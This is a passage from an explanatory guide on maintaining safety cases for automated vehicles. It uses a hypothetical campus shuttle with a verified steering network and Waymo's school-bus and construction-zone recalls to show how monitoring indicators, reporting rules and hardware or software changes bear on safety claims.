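| Inside the region, no part of the shuttle is outside the lane | Distance between the edge lines, monthly | Any stretch narrower than 3.2 m |
| The shuttle moves and steers as the proof describes | Offset from the magnets, at every step | One reading above 32 cm |
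| Assumptions fail at most once in 10,000 hours | Breaches of the proof's assumptions | Two in the first year |
| At most one departure in 32 seriously injures a pedestrian | People beside the lane at busy times | 20% more than the case assumed |

The second indicator comes from the proof, which shows that with a camera accurate to 10 cm, a shuttle that starts within 30 cm of the centre stays within 30 cm. The magnet detector is accurate to 2 cm, so a single reading of 35 cm means that the camera, a push or the network has exceeded one of the limits assumed in the proof. The shuttle is still well inside its safe region at that point, so the operator learns of the fault long before it causes an injury.

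The third indicator needs statistics. Before service, the shuttles drove 30,000 hours without a breach. Ten shuttles add 20,000 hours in the first year. If one breach occurs in the combined 50,000 hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 4.74/50,000, or about one in 10,500 hours, and the claim stands. With two breaches, the limit rises to 6.30/50,000, or about one in 7,900 hours, and the evidence no longer supports the claim. Two breaches don't show that the true rate is too high, and statistical proof of that might take years. The operator doesn't need that proof before acting, because the burden in a safety case is on the people who say the system is safe.

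### Reporting under the UN rules

The new UN rules require manufacturers to keep collecting evidence after approval and share it with the authorities, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.

The rules need to define what is worth reporting. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance from May 2026 supplies reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences" but creates no new obligations. Governments will not vote on the guidance before March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The UN Regulation could take effect before then, so the first manufacturers may have to work from a draft.

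Operators should also act on events that fall below the regulator's reporting threshold. The shuttle's reading of 35 cm, for example, would hardly count as a critical occurrence under any regulator's rules, but it shows that part of the safety case is wrong.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the signals. A safety case for a US robotaxi therefore needs a claim that the vehicle does this. Waymo's vehicles repeatedly failed to do so in autumn 2025, so the claim did not hold for them.

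Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, describes the cause. The vehicles had long had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a vehicle waiting behind or beside a school bus as being in the way, and the vehicle would drive on. Neither the features nor the new predictions were obviously dangerous alone. A test of the prediction software by itself might have shown nothing wrong, because the fault lay in how another part of the software used its output.

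Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and went past the extended stop arm. On the same day in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo stopped for a school bus and then drove around its front, close to children getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says the agency opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report of the Atlanta incident. Since the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

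Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a Waymo committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case, all affected vehicles had it. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions from those 56 days. In December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

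The school district in Austin, Texas, wanted a quicker remedy and asked Waymo, in a letter of 20 November, to stop running near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The district had counted 19 incidents, five of them in November after software updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Four days after the letter, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA, asked whether the company had done so. Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

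Some of the November incidents may have involved vehicles that hadn't yet received the correction, but that can't explain the incident of 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin before any other vehicle did. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms, though nobody was hurt.

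The correction may have worked as designed here, since the report mentions no confusion about blocking the bus. This time, a person's wrong answer led to the same behaviour. Waymo's recall dealt with one cause of the behaviour, but the claim that a vehicle stays stopped requires every cause to be under control. In a safety case, "every cause is under control" would be a side-claim, and January's incident shows that it was false. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

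On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date on which Waymo said every vehicle had the correction. The opening of the inquiry does not establish that the correction failed.

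"Most" is also hard to interpret without the total count. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, but almost a year passed between the correction and the new inquiry. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the correction and 30 in the 12 months after. Then 60% came after it, even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA treats the total count as confidential. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the actual rates.

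Waymo's defence has the same gap. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports the company's statement that it had received no citations since March. But those eight months include the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it. In January, in a statement quoted by CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo also said that its vehicles did better than human drivers, who had been passing Austin's school buses more than 10,000 times a year. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January. But Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so a comparison needs the number of stopped buses each group met. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for that number for each of its vehicles.

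The correction reached every vehicle, but the claim was still false, at least in January. NHTSA's inquiry will have to determine whether it has been true since March.

### When to reopen the case

The harm an event causes is a poor guide to whether it should reopen a safety case. The school bus incidents injured nobody, but they showed that a claim was false. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo says the vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If that estimate is right, the collision may be consistent with a claim that the vehicle matches a careful driver. The case should still be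 reopened to check, because the claim also depends on whether a careful driver would have been going slower near a school at that hour.

For the shuttle, the operator could agree in advance to reopen the relevant claims when any of these things happens:

- An indicator crosses its threshold.
- An incident, at this operator or another, reveals a hazard or cause that the case doesn't list.
- Someone changes the software, a sensor, the route or the number of shuttles.
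- The surroundings change, for example when the university opens a new building beside the loop.
- A year passes without any of the above.

The last item is there because a quiet year may mean only that the indicators aren't working.

While a reopened claim is unresolved, an operator can keep its vehicles running, stop them or narrow their operational design domain (ODD). Waymo narrowed the ODD in another case, after finding that its software could drive vehicles into standing water on faster roads. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent remedy, as NHTSA recorded in 2026.

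Waymo also restricted freeway driving after six events in April 2026 in which vehicles drove past closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company lifted the restrictions once it had improved how the vehicles learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify and address the root causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June.

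In both recalls, the first measure dealt with the known incidents, but the behaviour then came back in another form. An operator who narrows the ODD should therefore decide at the same time what evidence will justify widening it again. Fixing the cause of the known incidents isn't enough if the claim can fail for other reasons.

### Retraining, a wider ODD and a new sensor

Every change raises the question of which evidence still applies. Software that links proofs to the argument can rerun the formal checks automatically, but people have to decide about the rest. For the shuttle, the answers might be:

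| Change | What the developer must redo | What can usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained steering network | Verification of the command limits, the test of all 1,601 inputs, the check for reversed steering, tests of ride comfort and of passing bicycles | Lane survey, camera errors and recorded pushes, if the shuttle drives much as before |
| Service after dark | Main claim, hazard list, camera errors, counts of people beside the lane, tests of stopping for pedestrians | Verification of the network and the tests of its code |
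| New camera | Camera errors, delays, monitor limits, trials of the fallback | Lane survey and verification of the network |

The proof covers only lane-keeping, so it can miss other effects of retraining, even though retraining looks like the smallest change because the developer can repeat the proof in minutes. A retrained network might stay within its limits but turn back towards the centre more sharply, making a standing passenger fall. The shuttle no longer carries standing passengers, but someone could be walking to a seat. Waymo's September release shows why the tests after a change should be based on the claims in the whole case, not just on the component that changed.

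Replacing the camera can weaken the case more. Suppose the manufacturer stops making the old model, which was accurate to 10 cm, and the new one is accurate to 8 cm. The new camera's images take longer to process, so each measurement is one step old when the network uses it, which adds to the error.

If the shuttle is within *r* metres of the centre, the network sees an offset of at most *r* + 0.08 and commands at most 2(*r* + 0.08) + 0.2 m/s. In one step that command and a push can move the shuttle by up to 0.2*r* + 0.056. Adding the camera's own error gives a total measurement error of at most

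*v* = 0.2*r* + 0.136

Putting this into the bound from the proof gives

|next *x*| ≤ 0.8*r* + 0.2*v* + 0.04 = 0.84*r* + 0.0672

The shuttle stays within *r* if the right-hand side is no more than *r*, which requires *r* to be at least 0.42. So a shuttle that used to stay within 30 cm of the centre can now be up to 42 cm away. It is still inside the safe region, so a developer who repeated only the main proof would approve the new camera.

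Other parts of the case no longer hold. The monitor raises an alarm if the camera and the magnet detector disagree by more than 12 cm, but with the delay they can now differ by 24 cm when nothing is wrong. The shuttle would make needless emergency stops, each risking a rear collision. Raising the alarm limit to 24 cm would prevent these stops but let larger camera faults go unnoticed. The reading of 32 cm that used to reveal a broken assumption no longer does so, because it now occurs in normal operation.

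The switch to the fallback is also too slow. With the old camera, the shuttle could start 34 cm off centre, obey two more commands after the camera's error jumped to 50 cm, and still be inside its region. Starting from 42 cm, it can be 48 cm off centre after one command and outside the region, at 52 cm, after two.

The developer could timestamp each measurement and use the known command to correct for the movement since it was taken. This would remove most of the delay's effect but add software that needs its own verification. The alternative is to use a faster computer.

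Whichever remedy the developer chooses, the 30,000 hours of evidence about the old camera's errors don't apply to the new camera. Ten shuttles would need 18 months to collect another 30,000 hours. The developer can collect them without relying on the new camera by fitting both models to each shuttle, steering by the old one and recording the new one's measurements. The old cameras have to last that long, so the developer should start before the spares run out.
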